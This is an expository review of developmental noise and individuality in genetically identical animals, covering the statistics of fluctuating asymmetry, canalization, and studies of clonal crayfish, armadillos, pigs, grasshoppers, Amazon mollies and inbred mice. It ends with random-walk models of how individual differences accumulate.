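Suppose the same animal could develop many times. The values of R − L for one of its traits would have some standard deviation σ, which would be small if the animal were stable. But an animal develops only once, so the trait provides a single draw from this distribution. If one animal has a σ of 0.7 mm and another has a σ of 1.3 mm, the second is much less stable, but it will still be the more symmetrical of the two about 31% of the time.

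One can calculate how good a guide |R − L| is to σ in general. For animals with the same σ, |R − L| has an average of σ√(2/π) and a variance of σ²(1 − 2/π). Let *m* and *V* be the average and variance of |R − L| in the whole population, whose members may have different values of σ. The average of (R − L)² is V + m², and since R − L has an average of zero for every animal, this is also the average of σ². The variance that comes purely from the luck of the draw is therefore (1 − 2/π)(V + m²). The rest of V reflects real differences in σ, and its share of V is the repeatability:

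repeatability = 1 − (1 − 2/π)(V + m²)/V = 2/π − (π − 2)/(π · CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation of |R − L|, its standard deviation divided by its average. If every animal has the same σ, the CV is 0.76 and the repeatability is zero. However much σ varies, the repeatability cannot exceed 2/π, or about 0.64. (Michael Whitlock introduced this approach in 1996 with incorrect formulas, which Whitlock and Van Dongen each corrected two years later.)

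If the standard deviation of σ among individuals is 30% of its average, the CV of |R − L| rises only from 0.76 to 0.84, and the repeatability is about 0.13. The correlation between an animal's |R − L| and its σ is the square root of the repeatability, about 0.36. Measurement error lowers both the repeatability and the correlation. Houle's equations give a repeatability of 0.27 even when the standard deviation of the developmental variance (the variance of a single side) among individuals equals its average.

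Some real data look much more promising. In the leg bones of 188 olive sunbirds, the CV of |R − L| was 1.7, for which the formula gives a repeatability of 0.51. Houle doubts this interpretation because it requires stability to vary more than any trait biologists had previously studied. The formula attributes all the extra spread to differences in σ, but a few injured animals can also increase the spread. In Whitlock's sample of wolf jaws, leaving out one very lopsided wolf reduced the CV from 1.45 to about half that, which is close to the value expected if all wolves were equally stable. Van Dongen's simulations showed that a minority of antisymmetric animals also raises the CV. A high CV is therefore a reason to inspect the data for these causes before concluding that individuals differ in stability.

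Measuring more traits helps if they share the same level of stability. With σ varying by 30%, averaging ten independent traits would raise repeatability from 0.13 to about 0.59. But Houle points out that one animal's traits may not be equally stable, for instance if they form at different stages of growth, in which case averaging them helps less.

Comparing groups is much easier than comparing individuals. With 100 animals of equal stability, the standard error of the average |R − L| is about 8% of the average. A 50% difference in σ between two groups of that size would be clear, but a 10% difference would usually be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Fluctuating asymmetry is therefore better suited to comparing the stability of two clones than to identifying the unstable members of either.

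### Stability and canalization

*Canalization* is how well development reaches the same result despite genetic or environmental differences. It is easily confused with developmental stability, which concerns noise under one set of conditions. Suppose the wings of one fly clone average 2.0 mm at both 18 and 25 °C, but the left and right wings of the same fly often differ by 0.1 mm. This clone is well canalized against temperature but has low developmental stability. A less canalized but more stable clone might average 2.3 mm at 18 °C and 1.9 mm at 25 °C, with almost perfect symmetry at both.

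Researchers disagree about whether the same processes are responsible for developmental stability and canalization. If they are, individuals of a genotype with large left-right differences should also differ more from one another, and both kinds of variation should affect the same parts of the body. Debat and colleagues (2000) compared the two kinds of variation in the skulls of house mice, found that the patterns did not match, and concluded that stability and canalization were independent.

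Breuker, Patterson and Klingenberg (2006) came to nearly the opposite conclusion for the shape of fruit fly wings. They compared many genotypes under controlled conditions and found that those with more asymmetrical wing shapes also varied more between individuals. The two kinds of variation also involved similar changes of shape. They found no such correlation for wing size, even in the same flies.

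The agreement in wing shape is weaker evidence for a shared basis than it appears. When flies have the same genotype and nearly the same surroundings, much of the variation between them comes from developmental noise. Noise that acts on each wing separately contributes both to asymmetry and to differences between flies, so the two measures would tend to rise together even if a separate mechanism protected flies against environmental changes such as heat. A stronger test would be to raise each genotype in several environments and check whether the most symmetrical genotypes also change least from one environment to another. For now, a shared basis seems plausible for some traits and unlikely for others, and fluctuating asymmetry is not a reliable measure of canalization.

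### The dispute over stress, fitness and attractiveness

In the 1970s, Valentine, Soulé and Samollow found that marine fish were more asymmetrical in the polluted coastal waters of southern California than in cleaner waters to the north and south. Researchers liked the idea that stress could be detected with a pair of calipers, and they soon used asymmetry to assess the quality of individuals too. In 1992, Anders Møller described an experiment in which he altered the tail feathers of male barn swallows, and reported that females preferred males with symmetrical feathers. By 2011, when *Developmental Stability Covaries with Genome-Wide and Single-Locus Heterozygosity in House Sparrows* appeared, studies had linked developmental stability to fecundity, attractiveness, competitive ability, resistance to parasites and survival, but many results were inconclusive.

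The correlations with attractiveness were the first to be challenged. In 1999 Palmer argued that selective reporting had exaggerated them, since small studies tended to report larger effects than large ones. One would expect this pattern if small studies with weak results went unpublished. In the same year, Leigh Simmons and colleagues reported that the effects had shrunk during the 1990s. Some of the original studies may also have measured the wrong kind of asymmetry. According to Van Dongen, a reanalysis by Rowe, Repasky and Palmer (1997) found that several studies linking symmetrical sexual ornaments to good condition had probably measured antisymmetry that depended on the size of the ornament.

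Researchers also disagreed about how heritable asymmetry is. A meta-analysis by Møller and Randy Thornhill (1997) estimated its heritability at 0.19, while critics, according to Van Dongen, preferred values between 0 and 0.1. Repeatability sets an upper limit on heritability, so a heritability of 0.19 for a single trait would require σ to vary by about 40% between individuals, even if genes determined σ completely. Variation that large is possible, but it is a lot to assume.

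Steven Gangestad and Thornhill defended the idea by arguing that, because |R − L| is such a poor guide to σ, a weak correlation with asymmetry may reflect a strong one with stability. If σ varies by 30%, an observed correlation of 0.10 between asymmetry and health implies a correlation of about 0.28 between σ and health. Likewise, a heritability of 0.05 for asymmetry would imply one of about 0.4 for σ. They also found in several large data sets that asymmetries in different traits were correlated about as strongly as their model predicted.

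The arithmetic is sound, so small correlations do not refute the idea. But the correction also multiplies any bias in the published results. If selective reporting has raised a true correlation of zero to 0.10, the correction turns it into 0.28. The same calculation casts doubt on the larger correlations claimed early on, because if asymmetry is linked to health through σ, a single trait's asymmetry should not correlate with health at much more than 0.36. Mate choice may be an exception, because a female might respond directly to a crooked tail, whatever it indicates about the male's development.

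Later work suggests that any effects in humans are modest. In a meta-analysis, Van Dongen and Gangestad (2011), who had disagreed on some of these questions, found a weak average association between asymmetry and measures of health and quality, which weakened further when they adjusted for publication bias. Van Dongen and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between facial asymmetry and how attractive men and women thought they were, although self-assessment is a poor substitute for the judgment of others. *Socioeconomic Status Is Not Related with Facial Fluctuating Asymmetry* (2017) reported no relationship with social position in Latin American populations, where poverty might have been expected to act as a stress during growth.

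The link with stress is better supported in animals and plants, though still inconsistent. Graham, Raz and colleagues, in *Fluctuating asymmetry* (2010), conclude that asymmetry increases under both environmental and genetic stress, "though responses are often inconsistent". *Pelvic Girdle Fluctuating Asymmetry in the Domestic Cat (Felis catus)* (2026) cautions against treating asymmetry as a specific response to any one stressor.

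Ordinary developmental noise may explain part of the inconsistency. Babbitt observes that people who use asymmetry to detect stress often assume that internal noise is minimal. But if noise under good conditions gives R − L a variance of 9, and a pollutant adds 1, the average of |R − L| rises by only about 5%. Researchers would need more than 1,500 animals in each group for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Whether a study of 50 fish from each of two bays found an effect would depend largely on luck.

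## How widely clones differ from trait to trait

Left-right differences reveal only the noise that acts on each side of an animal separately. To measure how much whole animals differ, researchers need many genetically identical individuals, which the marbled crayfish (*Procambarus virginalis*) can provide. The species is all female, and its unfertilized eggs develop into young that are genetically identical to their mother and to one another. A clutch can contain 400 eggs, and the young can reproduce after five or six months.

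The species is only a few decades old. Vogt (2022), in *Environmental Adaptation of Genetically Uniform Organisms with the Help of Epigenetic Mechanisms*, traces it to a single female of the Florida slough crayfish, *Procambarus fallax*, whose descendants have three sets of chromosomes instead of two. It appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995, and owners have since released it into lakes and rivers in Europe, Africa and Asia. Geneticists compared 19 animals from 15 wild populations with laboratory specimens and found differences at 16,564 of the genome's 3.7 billion bases, only about 4% of them in coding regions.

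Vogt and colleagues published a detailed account of how these clones differ in 2008, when they still assigned the animal to another species, *Procambarus alleni*. Their genetic check covered only two variable stretches of DNA, which matched across 21 marbled crayfish. The later genomes are much stronger evidence that hidden genetic differences can't explain much of the variation.

### Raising crayfish under uniform conditions

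The researchers compared animals from the same clutch. The young stay attached to the underside of the mother's abdomen until they begin to feed. After that, clutch-mates received the same tap water, temperature and light, and more pellets of a single brand than they could eat. The young are transparent enough that the researchers could check that each one had food in its stomach. Vogt did all the experiments and took all the body measurements, so differences between observers could not add to the variation.

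The researchers used only clutches whose embryos had developed at an even pace, although some clutches developed unevenly under the same conditions. The results may therefore understate the variation that arises before hatching.

### Putting the traits on one scale

Crayfish grow by molting, and researchers number the stages between molts. Vogt and colleagues measured the carapace (the shell over the head and thorax) of 182 juveniles at stages 2 to 6 and counted the smell organs on their antennae and the taste organs on their front legs. Among batch-mates at the same stage, these traits had a relative spread of only 4 to 6%.

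Eight batch-mates raised together in one aquarium differed far more in their life histories. One first laid eggs 157 days after hatching, and another not until day 531. By day 430, one had produced 219 young that reached the first independent stage, while two had produced none. The researchers killed three of the eight on day 626 to study their DNA. The other five died naturally at 437 to 910 days old.

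Relative spread puts these traits on one scale. The last three values below follow from the records of the individual animals.

| Trait | Animals | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Carapace length, at a given stage | 182 | 4% |
| Number of taste organs, at a given stage | 182 | 5% |
| Number of smell organs, at a given stage | 182 | 6% |
| Natural lifespan | 5 | 28% |
| Age at first spawning | 8 | 52% |
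| Young produced by day 430 | 8 | 91% |

These estimates rest on only five deaths and eight first spawnings. If the ages are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the relative spread is about 17 to 81% for lifespan and 35 to 107% for age at first spawning. Even the lower limits are well above 6%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. But the eight females shared a tank and could have affected one another, so they are weaker evidence than eight females in separate tanks would be.

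The spawning dates also suggest that the large spread may have come from much smaller differences. All seven surviving females laid eggs between days 497 and 531, including the two that had never spawned before. The tank had natural daylight, and its temperature varied between 18 and 23.5 °C, so the season may have affected when they could spawn. If so, a female that was slightly too small when one favorable period began might have had to wait months for the next. A few days' difference in growth could then delay first spawning by many months, much as a small difference in molecule counts can determine whether a gene switches on.

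### Whether noise depends on the kind of trait

In a 2015 review of many species, Vogt concluded that genetically identical organisms usually differ least in body measurements and most in life history and behavior. Atlas of Science's *Epigenetic phenotype diversification helps animals to adapt to changing and new environments* ranks behavior as the most variable and uses this ranking to explain why identical twins look so similar but often have different preferences.

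Body weight does not fit this ranking easily. Like carapace length, it is a measurement of the body, yet in one group of crayfish the heaviest animal weighed about 20 times as much as the lightest on day 164. Part of the contrast with the 4% spread in length arises because weight increases with the cube of length. If the animals had the same shape, the heaviest would have been only about 2.7 times as long as the lightest. The factor of 20 also compares the two extremes, whereas 4% is a standard deviation. In a group of ten with a 4% standard deviation, the longest animal would typically be about 13% longer than the shortest. Even after both adjustments, the crayfish in the weight comparison differed much more in size than those in the length comparison.

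A more important reason is that the researchers compared lengths at the same stage but weights at the same age. The young of one clutch completed the first two stages at nearly the same pace, but once they began to feed, the fastest passed through stage 3 in 10 days and the slowest in 27. On day 35, five of the 32 were in stage 3, 19 in stage 4 and eight in stage 5. Judging by the measurements of the 182 juveniles, the carapace lengthens by roughly 15% from one stage to the next. The spread in length among these 32 animals on day 35 was therefore probably about 10%, more than twice the spread among animals at the same stage, and it would have widened as the fast growers pulled further ahead.

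Vogt's ranking may therefore depend partly on how long differences in each trait have had to build up. Crayfish vary little in size at a given stage but a lot in how long they take to reach it, and small differences in growth can accumulate over months. Lifespan and total offspring also reflect everything that has happened to an animal during its life. A fairer test would compare body measurements and life-history traits over the same period in the same animals.

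Relative spread also depends on where a scale starts. Counting the age at first spawning from day 150 rather than hatching would raise its relative spread from 52% to about 108%, although the dates would be the same. This problem is worse for behavior. A boldness score from 1 to 5 has no natural zero, so nobody can say whether its relative spread is larger than that of carapace length.

Vogt and colleagues described most of the crayfish behavior they saw without scoring it. Some crayfish molted in the morning and others in the evening or at night, a few always rested on their backs, and some mothers left decaying eggs in the clutch while most removed them. These descriptions make it plausible that the clones had individual habits. But without repeated measurements of each animal, we can't calculate how much of the variation in behavior was lasting, so these observations can't establish that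 behavior varies more than other traits.

Color doesn't fit on the scale either, because how much it varies depends on how much detail one records. The researchers examined several hundred crayfish and found that each had its own pattern of spots or marbling, which they attributed mainly to the kind of patterning process Turing described. They followed ten adults for up to 880 days and found that an animal's pattern grew with it but changed only slightly. A mother's pattern didn't predict her daughters'. Color seems the most variable trait of all if every pattern counts as unique, but someone who recorded only whether a crayfish was marbled would have found no variation.

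An animal that is unusual in one trait isn't necessarily unusual in others. Among batch-mates at the same stage, carapace length accounted for about 11% of the variation in the number of taste organs and almost none of the variation in the number of smell organs. This is evidence against all the variation having a single cause, such as the amount of yolk in each egg.

### Crowding and dominance

Most of the crayfish lived in groups, so competition may have produced some of the differences. Vogt and colleagues put food pellets in several places to prevent crayfish from guarding them, and never saw one do so. They also raised batch-mates singly in the wells of a laboratory plate, where growth varied about as widely as it did in groups. Four others kept in separate aquariums for 350 days also diverged. Competition therefore can't be the only cause, but four animals are too few to tell how much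 of the variation in the communal tanks came from living together.

Housing affected how much the crayfish differed. The researchers divided one clutch among three kinds of container at 21 °C. Twenty-five days after hatching, the young in a large aquarium with shelter spanned four developmental stages (standard deviation 0.8 stages). Those in a smaller aquarium and in small net-lined containers were in only two neighboring stages (standard deviation 0.5). A single figure for noise in growth therefore cannot describe this clone in all housing.

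In another experiment, the researchers put five siblings of the same size, none of them aggressive, into a small aquarium without shelter. They did this three times. A hierarchy began to form when the animals reached stage 7 and their claws hardened. Within 34 days, each group had one dominant crayfish, one or two of middle rank, and two or three subordinates. The dominant crayfish became increasingly aggressive and grew much faster than the subordinates, even though all of them had unlimited food and ate regularly. Such pronounced hierarchies did not form when the animals had shelter.

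In crayfish that reproduce sexually, biologists usually attribute the link between dominance and fast growth to genes for aggression and efficient digestion. This experiment showed that the link can arise without genetic differences. Vogt and colleagues suggested that slight initial differences in physiology or behavior grew because animals that won early encounters became more aggressive and won more. That is plausible, but they did not measure such differences before the contests. An accident in the first encounter, such as one crayfish approaching another from behind, could have had the same effect. Under the narrow definition of developmental noise, initial differences within the animals would count, but such an accident would not.

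### Fixed plans and variable details

Marbled crayfish may be unusually variable. Gatzmann, Falckenhayn and colleagues (2018), in *The methylome of the marbled crayfish*, found that gene activity varied more among marbled crayfish than among slough crayfish, the sexually reproducing species that marbled crayfish descend from. They had only three muscle samples from each species and did not test whether the difference affects the animals' bodies or behavior. Still, the finding is a reason to check the pattern in other clones.

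Nine-banded armadillos are useful for studying differences between clones because they bear litters of identical quadruplets. Science News' *50 years ago, armadillos hinted that DNA wasn’t destiny* reprints a 1968 report on 64 armadillos, which described the quadruplets as "often not identical". However, Hock and Knight, in *Size and growth variance within and among armadillo clones (Dasypus novemcinctus)*, measured weight, head length and tail length in four litters up to weaning, and found less variation within litters than between them at every age. Littermates also shared a womb and were living with their mother, so their resemblance is not entirely genetic.

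Some parts of the skeleton vary even less. *Body temperatures, life history, and skeletal morphology in the nine-banded armadillo* describes CT scans of 12 litters of quadruplets. Every animal had seven neck vertebrae, like nearly all mammals. Most had three sacral vertebrae, which connect the spine to the pelvis, but some of one mother's offspring had two.

Very similar armadillos can still have lasting individual differences. Ballouz, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *The transcriptional legacy of developmental stochasticity*, took blood from five sets of quadruplets three times over 18 months. Overall gene activity was almost the same within a set, with a correlation of about 0.99. But armadillos inherit two versions of many genes, one from each parent, and siblings differed in how much they used each version. In the three female sets, the balance between versions on the X chromosome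 was stable enough for the researchers to correctly identify an average of 2.56 of the four sisters from samples taken at other times, compared with one expected from guessing.

Results from cloned pigs are harder to interpret. *Hierarchical Phenotypic and Epigenetic Variation in Cloned Swine* (Archer, Dindot and colleagues, 2003) found that clones varied less than naturally bred pigs in some traits and just as much in others. *Behavioral variation among cloned pigs* (Archer, Friend and colleagues, 2003) tested food preferences, temperament and use of time, and found that the clones' behavior varied at least as much as that of the controls. This is weak evidence that genes matter little, because the researchers had only two litters of clones, with five and four pigs, and two control litters of four. With five clones and four controls, a standard one-sided test would find that the clones varied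 less only if the controls' variance was at least about 6.6 times as large. If genes accounted for half the variance among the controls, the expected ratio would be only two, and the test would usually miss the difference.

The cloning procedure can also add variation, as Søndergaard, Herskin and colleagues point out in *Effect of genetic homogeneity on behavioural variability in an object recognition test*. To make these pigs, technicians put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, which then has to reset a genome that had been active in adult tissue. According to *Phenotypic variation in cloned swine is corrected in the F1 generation*, the variation disappeared in the clones' offspring, so the procedure probably caused some of it. Crayfish and armadillos clone themselves naturally, so they don't have this source of variation.

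Grasshoppers, some of which can reproduce without mating, show most clearly which features are fixed and which vary. Leao and colleagues summarize work that Corey Goodman and others began in the 1970s on the nerve cells behind the ocelli, three small eyes separate from the large compound eyes. Normally 17 of these cells are large, and a dye makes each one visible along its whole length. Some isogenic lines consistently had more or fewer than 17, so the number depends on the genotype. Within a line, the position of a cell's body could vary by several hundred micrometers, but the path of its axon, the fiber that carries its signals, varied by only about 20 micrometers. Genes also determined whether a cell formed connections with a particular target, but not how many it formed.

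Comparing lines is important because uniform conditions, as well as genes, could explain why a feature never varies within one clone. If the feature differs consistently between lines in the same conditions, genes must be involved. The grasshopper results also show that a neuron's target can be the same in every member of a clone while its position and number of connections differ, so it is misleading to describe the whole neuron as either fixed or variable.

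The crayfish's smell organs also vary in some respects and stay constant in others. The last segment of the antenna always has three, while each of the other segments that bear them can have one to four. Genetically identical animals can therefore share a body plan down to fine details and still differ widely in features that the plan does not fix. Some of those differences may matter to the animal. Each smell organ contains more than 100 nerve endings that connect to the brain, so a crayfish with a few extra organs also has a slightly different brain.

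## When individuality begins and how it grows

Crayfish hierarchies take weeks to form, but clones may behave differently long before they first fight. Lasting differences in behavior could exist at birth, build up gradually afterward, or appear fairly abruptly. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, linked each possibility to a different kind of cause. Differences at birth would suggest chance events in the embryo or the mother's influence. A gradual build-up would suggest that an animal's behavior and its experiences reinforce each other. An abrupt change would suggest a *sensitive period*, a stage of life when experience has an unusually strong effect.

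To find out which is right, researchers have to measure the same animals repeatedly from the start of life. If differences exist at birth, repeatability (the share of variation that lies between individuals) should be high on the first day, and early behavior should predict later behavior. If differences build up gradually, repeatability should start near zero and rise. If they appear in a sensitive period, repeatability should jump, and behavior before the jump should poorly predict behavior after it. Small differences could also exist at birth and grow later.

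Repeatability can rise because each animal behaves more consistently, even if the differences between the animals' averages don't grow. For example, if the variance among individuals stays at 20 while the variance within them falls from 80 to 20, repeatability rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

### Clonal fish raised alone

The Amazon molly (*Poecilia formosa*) is a small, all-female freshwater fish that descends from a cross between two other species of molly. A female must mate with a male of a related species for her eggs to develop, but the embryos don't use his genes, so her young are clones of her. She bears live young and doesn't care for them, so researchers can separate them the day they are born. They can't do this with mice, which need their mothers for weeks.

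In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) tested whether isolation would remove individuality. They took broods from seven mothers, all sisters from a single brood, and divided each brood among three treatments. The fish lived alone either from birth or after spending their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one into a circular arena four times, two days apart, and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

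Repeatability was 0.35 in the fish that had always lived alone, 0.35 in those with 7 days of company and 0.29 in those with 28 days. Individuality therefore does not require direct contact with other fish. Whether contact has any effect is less certain, because the 95% intervals were wide (0.13 to 0.52 for the isolated fish and 0.09 to 0.51 for the most social ones) and even the most social fish had lived alone for three weeks before the tests.

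The isolated fish weren't completely cut off from one another. Four of them shared a tank with sponge dividers that let water through, and mollies recognize each other by smell. Bierbach and colleagues also mention slight differences in temperature and in where the food ended up. Because the first test came at seven weeks, the experiment couldn't show when the behavioral differences had begun.

### Differences on the first day of life

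Laskowski and colleagues moved mollies into separate compartments on the day they were born and photographed them every three seconds for 11 hours a day. They obtained complete records for 26 fish from eight mothers over 70 days. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.80.

That figure comes from 11 hourly measurements on a single day. A newborn still stressed by being netted might swim slowly all that day and normally afterward, which would also produce a high repeatability. The later weeks are better evidence that at least some of the early differences lasted, because fish that swam faster than others in the first week still tended to do so in the tenth. Neither body size nor growth rate explained the differences.

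As the fish aged over the ten weeks, their average speeds also diverged further, and repeatability rose gradually. After the first weeks, a fish's behavior became a better guide to its behavior five weeks later. The mollies therefore seem to follow the mixed pattern, in which differences exist very early and then grow.

A difference seen on the first day may have arisen after birth. Mollies usually give birth around dawn, and the caretakers found the young later in the morning, so brood-mates had some time together before anyone separated them. Laskowski and colleagues acknowledge that different experiences in those hours could have started the divergence.

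### Growing up with a predator

In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) used more fish and asked whether stress changes how much clones differ. They split the broods of 13 mothers between two sets of tanks and tracked 107 young for their first 28 days. The water in one set also ran through a tank with a cichlid, which mollies treat as a predator. Twice a week the cichlid ate a small molly of another species, which added to the water the chemicals that injured fish release from their skin. The young mollies could smell the predator but not see it.

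The mollies in this water swam somewhat more slowly and spent more time near their refuge than the fish in clean water, but differed from one another just as much. In both groups, repeatability started low and rose over the four weeks. It passed 0.5 for refuge use but stayed below 0.2 for swimming speed until after the third week. For refuge use, part of the rise came from individual fish becoming more consistent, because the variance within individuals fell sharply after the first week.

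Gallagher and colleagues concluded that individuality originates before birth, since stress after birth did not change it. But differences might also build up after birth through a process unaffected by the smell of a predator. The low repeatability in the first days also fits a gradual build-up better than fully formed differences at birth. The predator treatment shows only that this particular stress neither created nor suppressed much individuality.

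A visible predator had a different effect. In *Predator exposure early in life shapes behavioral development and individual variation*, Scherer, Laskowski and colleagues (2024) raised two-week-old mollies for four weeks with or without a cichlid in view at feeding time. With the cichlid, individual differences stayed stable and were often smaller. Without it, the fish diverged in feeding time but became more alike in activity. Surroundings can therefore affect how much clones differ, and the differences don't always widen with age. Perhaps a predator in view at feeding time leaves fewer sensible ways to behave than a constant smell does.

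### How much comes from the mother

Gallagher and colleagues also divided the variance in each behavior into the share associated with a fish's mother, the share associated with the individual fish, and the remaining variation within individuals.

| Behavior | Between mothers | Between individuals with the same mother | Within individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming speed | 0.659 | 0.059 | 0.282 |
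| Refuge use | 0.021 | 0.267 | 0.712 |

Knowing a fish's mother thus helped greatly in predicting its speed but hardly helped in predicting how much it would hide. Genetic differences can't explain this, because the mothers were clones too. The mothers' own swimming speeds did not predict those of their young either. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the cause may be differences in the nutrients or hormones that mothers supply, or in chemical marks on the DNA. The maternal share also includes anything else that siblings had in common, such as the tank where they were born. With only 13 mothers, the 95% interval for this share runs from 0.37 to 0.89.

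In 2022, Laskowski and colleagues found no evidence that the mother mattered. Gallagher and colleagues think their own larger sample let them separate differences between mothers from differences between individuals more accurately. This could explain the different results if the maternal effect were modest, but in Gallagher's data mothers accounted for about 92% of the lasting differences in speed (0.659 out of 0.718). If the same had been true in 2022, siblings would have swum at nearly the same speed and broods would have differed widely, and this should have been detectable even with 26 fish from eight mothers. It seems more likely that the maternal effect was smaller in the earlier experiment, perhaps because the mothers or their breeding tanks were more alike.

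Some of the disagreement about repeatability comes from how it is calculated. Gallagher and colleagues left out differences between mothers, so the average repeatability of swimming speed was only about 0.17 (0.059 divided by 0.341). Counting every lasting difference between fish gives 0.72, which is no lower than the first-day value from 2022. The fish in the later experiment also had their own characteristic speeds, but the lasting differences were mostly between offspring of different mothers rather than between siblings.

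Maternal effects are therefore a serious alternative to developmental noise as an explanation of individuality, more so for some behaviors than for others. On the 2026 estimates, lasting differences caused by chance events in the individual embryo or afterward could account for at most about 6% of the total variance in speed and about 27% in refuge use. An experimenter would have concluded that individuality came mostly from the mother after measuring only speed, but the opposite after measuring only refuge use.

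### Mice that grow apart in one enclosure

In 2013, Freund and colleagues reported an experiment with 40 female mice of one inbred strain. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints their report with explanatory notes. The mice lived together for three months in a large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes. Each carried a tiny transponder, and 20 antennas recorded where it went.

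The researchers measured how evenly each mouse used the space, a quantity they called *roaming entropy*. If p_i is the share of time that a mouse spends near antenna *i*, its roaming entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i. Dividing this by its highest possible value gives a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 antennas, a mouse that divides its time equally between two of them scores 0.23, even if it runs back and forth between them all night, and one that divides its time equally among ten scores 0.77.

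The variance in total roaming grew 22-fold between the first and last quarters of the experiment. Much of this growth occurred because Freund and colleagues added each quarter's roaming to the previous total. If every mouse had kept roaming at its first-quarter level, its total would have quadrupled by the last quarter, and the variance would have grown 16-fold. A mouse's first-quarter roaming would then also have predicted how fast its total rose, but the researchers found no significant relationship (p = 0.074). New differences therefore appear to have emerged while the mice lived together, although with a p-value that low, the early differences may also have had some influence.

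In *Early-life environmental enrichment generates persistent individualized behavior in mice*, Zocher, Schilling and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of running totals by calculating repeatability separately for each three-week period. They followed another 40 mice for six months in 35 connected cages. Repeatability was indistinguishable from zero for the first six weeks, rose until the fourth month and then leveled off. The early estimates are weak because technical problems left only nine nights of data from those six weeks. The later pattern is clearer. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* also reports that differences in roaming grew among 38 mice over 12 weeks.

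Zocher and colleagues also returned a second group of mice to ordinary cages after three months in the enclosure. Three months later, these mice still varied more in how they explored objects than mice that had always lived in ordinary cages. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) found that only some traits were more variable in mice from such an enclosure than in mice from ordinary cages.

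The mice that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, which is involved in memory and navigation and keeps producing neurons in adult mice. The correlation was 0.46 in the 2013 experiment, so roaming was associated with about 21% of the variance in new neurons. The amount of movement had no significant association with them. Zocher and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variance. Exploration may stimulate the growth of neurons, new neurons may make a mouse explore more, or some earlier difference may affect both. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* treats the causal role of new neurons in individuality as an open question.

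These experiments can't show whether the mice differed at birth, because the mice entered the enclosures at five weeks old, after spending weeks with their mothers. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that differences in care among inbred mothers correlate with their pups' behavior and production of new neurons. Freund and colleagues took mice from as many litters as possible, which kept one or two litters from dominating the results, but differences between mothers could still have affected them.

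### Feedback between behavior and experience

Freund and colleagues suggested that small initial differences in behavior led the mice to have different experiences, which changed their brains and later behavior. This is *positive feedback*, in which a difference produces effects that make it larger. *Negative feedback* makes a difference smaller, as when an animal that has eaten more than usual becomes less hungry.

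Competition can produce strong positive feedback. Michael Sheehan, a biologist at Cornell University, and colleagues studied free-living, genetically identical mice, whose males compete for territory much more than the females do. WHCP (2025), a radio station, reported the researchers' example of a male that happens to win a fight over food with an identical rival, grows bigger as a result and is more likely to win the next fight. The males soon separated into those with access to resources and those without, while the females stayed much more alike. This difference between the sexes is better evidence for feedback than divergence alone, because luck has larger consequences for the males, although the sexes also differ in ways other than how much they compete.

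Bierbach and colleagues found no such effect in mollies kept together. Their fish had unlimited food, so winning an encounter may have gained them little. But crayfish without shelter formed hierarchies even with unlimited food, so this can't be the whole explanation. Young mollies in groups of four may not fight over anything that affects how active they are weeks later.

Animals can also change their own experiences without competing. In *Beyond nature, nurture, and chance*, Barde, Renner and colleagues (2025) let genetically identical female mice in one enclosure choose how much to engage with a learning task, and the mice built up different learning histories. A slight difference in willingness to try the task could then lead to a difference in knowledge.

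### Chance that accumulates

Feedback may not be necessary at all. Ehlman, McNamara and colleagues (2026), in *Gradual development and chance beget individuality*, argue that lasting differences will arise whenever a trait develops in small steps and chance affects those steps. Their simplest model is a random walk:

b(t + 1) = b(t) + ε(t)

Here b(t) is an animal's behavior at step *t*, and ε(t) is a random change that averages zero and has variance s². All animals start with the same value and follow the same rule. An animal that happens to move up has no tendency to rise further or fall back, so on average it keeps its lead.

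After *t* steps, the variance among the animals is t × s², which keeps growing, while each animal still moves only a little from one step to the next, so repeatability approaches 1. For six consecutive measurements beginning at step *t*, repeatability works out to about (t + 1.3)/(t + 2.5), or 0.91 after 10 steps and 0.98 after 50. Because s² cancels out, even very slight noise eventually makes almost all the variation lasting in this model. The size of the noise does matter if the trait has upper and lower limits, because large steps can carry an animal across much of the possible range at once, and its earlier position soon stops predicting its later one.

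The differences can also disappear. In another version of the model, Ehlman and colleagues gave all the animals the same target, which each animal approached by a fixed amount at each step plus some noise. Repeatability was high on the way to the target and fell almost to zero once the animals had reached it. It fell because the model assumes that, near the target, an animal's next value depends on the target and fresh noise, and no longer on its earlier values. Experiments would have to establish whether this happens in real animals.

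More realistic versions include learning. The simulated animals don't know at first whether food is plentiful, and they adjust how much they forage as they find food. Where food is plentiful, a few lucky finds encourage an animal to forage more, which gives it further evidence that food is plentiful. Where food is scarce, the feedback is negative, because an animal that forages more learns sooner that foraging is hardly worth the effort. Individual differences arose in both cases but shrank as the animals became certain about how plentiful food was. In a version where finding food improved an animal's skill, early luck led to better foraging and the animals kept diverging.

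Laskowski and colleagues note that researchers usually take growing differences between individuals, like those among the mollies, as a sign of positive feedback, but a random walk produces such differences without any feedback. A random walk also reproduces their finding that later behavior is the better predictor. The correlation between an animal's behavior at step *t* and its behavior *k* steps later is √(t/(t + k)). With one step a week, this gives 0.41 between weeks one and six and 0.71 between weeks five and ten. It gives only 0.32 between weeks one and ten, but the mollies' behavior in those two weeks was strongly correlated. The mollies therefore probably did not start out identical, which agrees with the differences on their first day.

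To detect feedback, researchers would have to check whether animals already above average tend to rise further. One can model such effects by measuring behavior from the group average and multiplying b(t) in the equation by a constant *a*. When *a* is 1, the equation describes the random walk. When *a* is 1.1, a lead of 1 grows to 2.6 on average in ten steps, and when *a* is 0.9, it shrinks to 0.35. In Freund's study, the mice that roamed most at first did not clearly pull further ahead, so accumulated chance may explain the group's divergence at least as well as feedback from initial differences.

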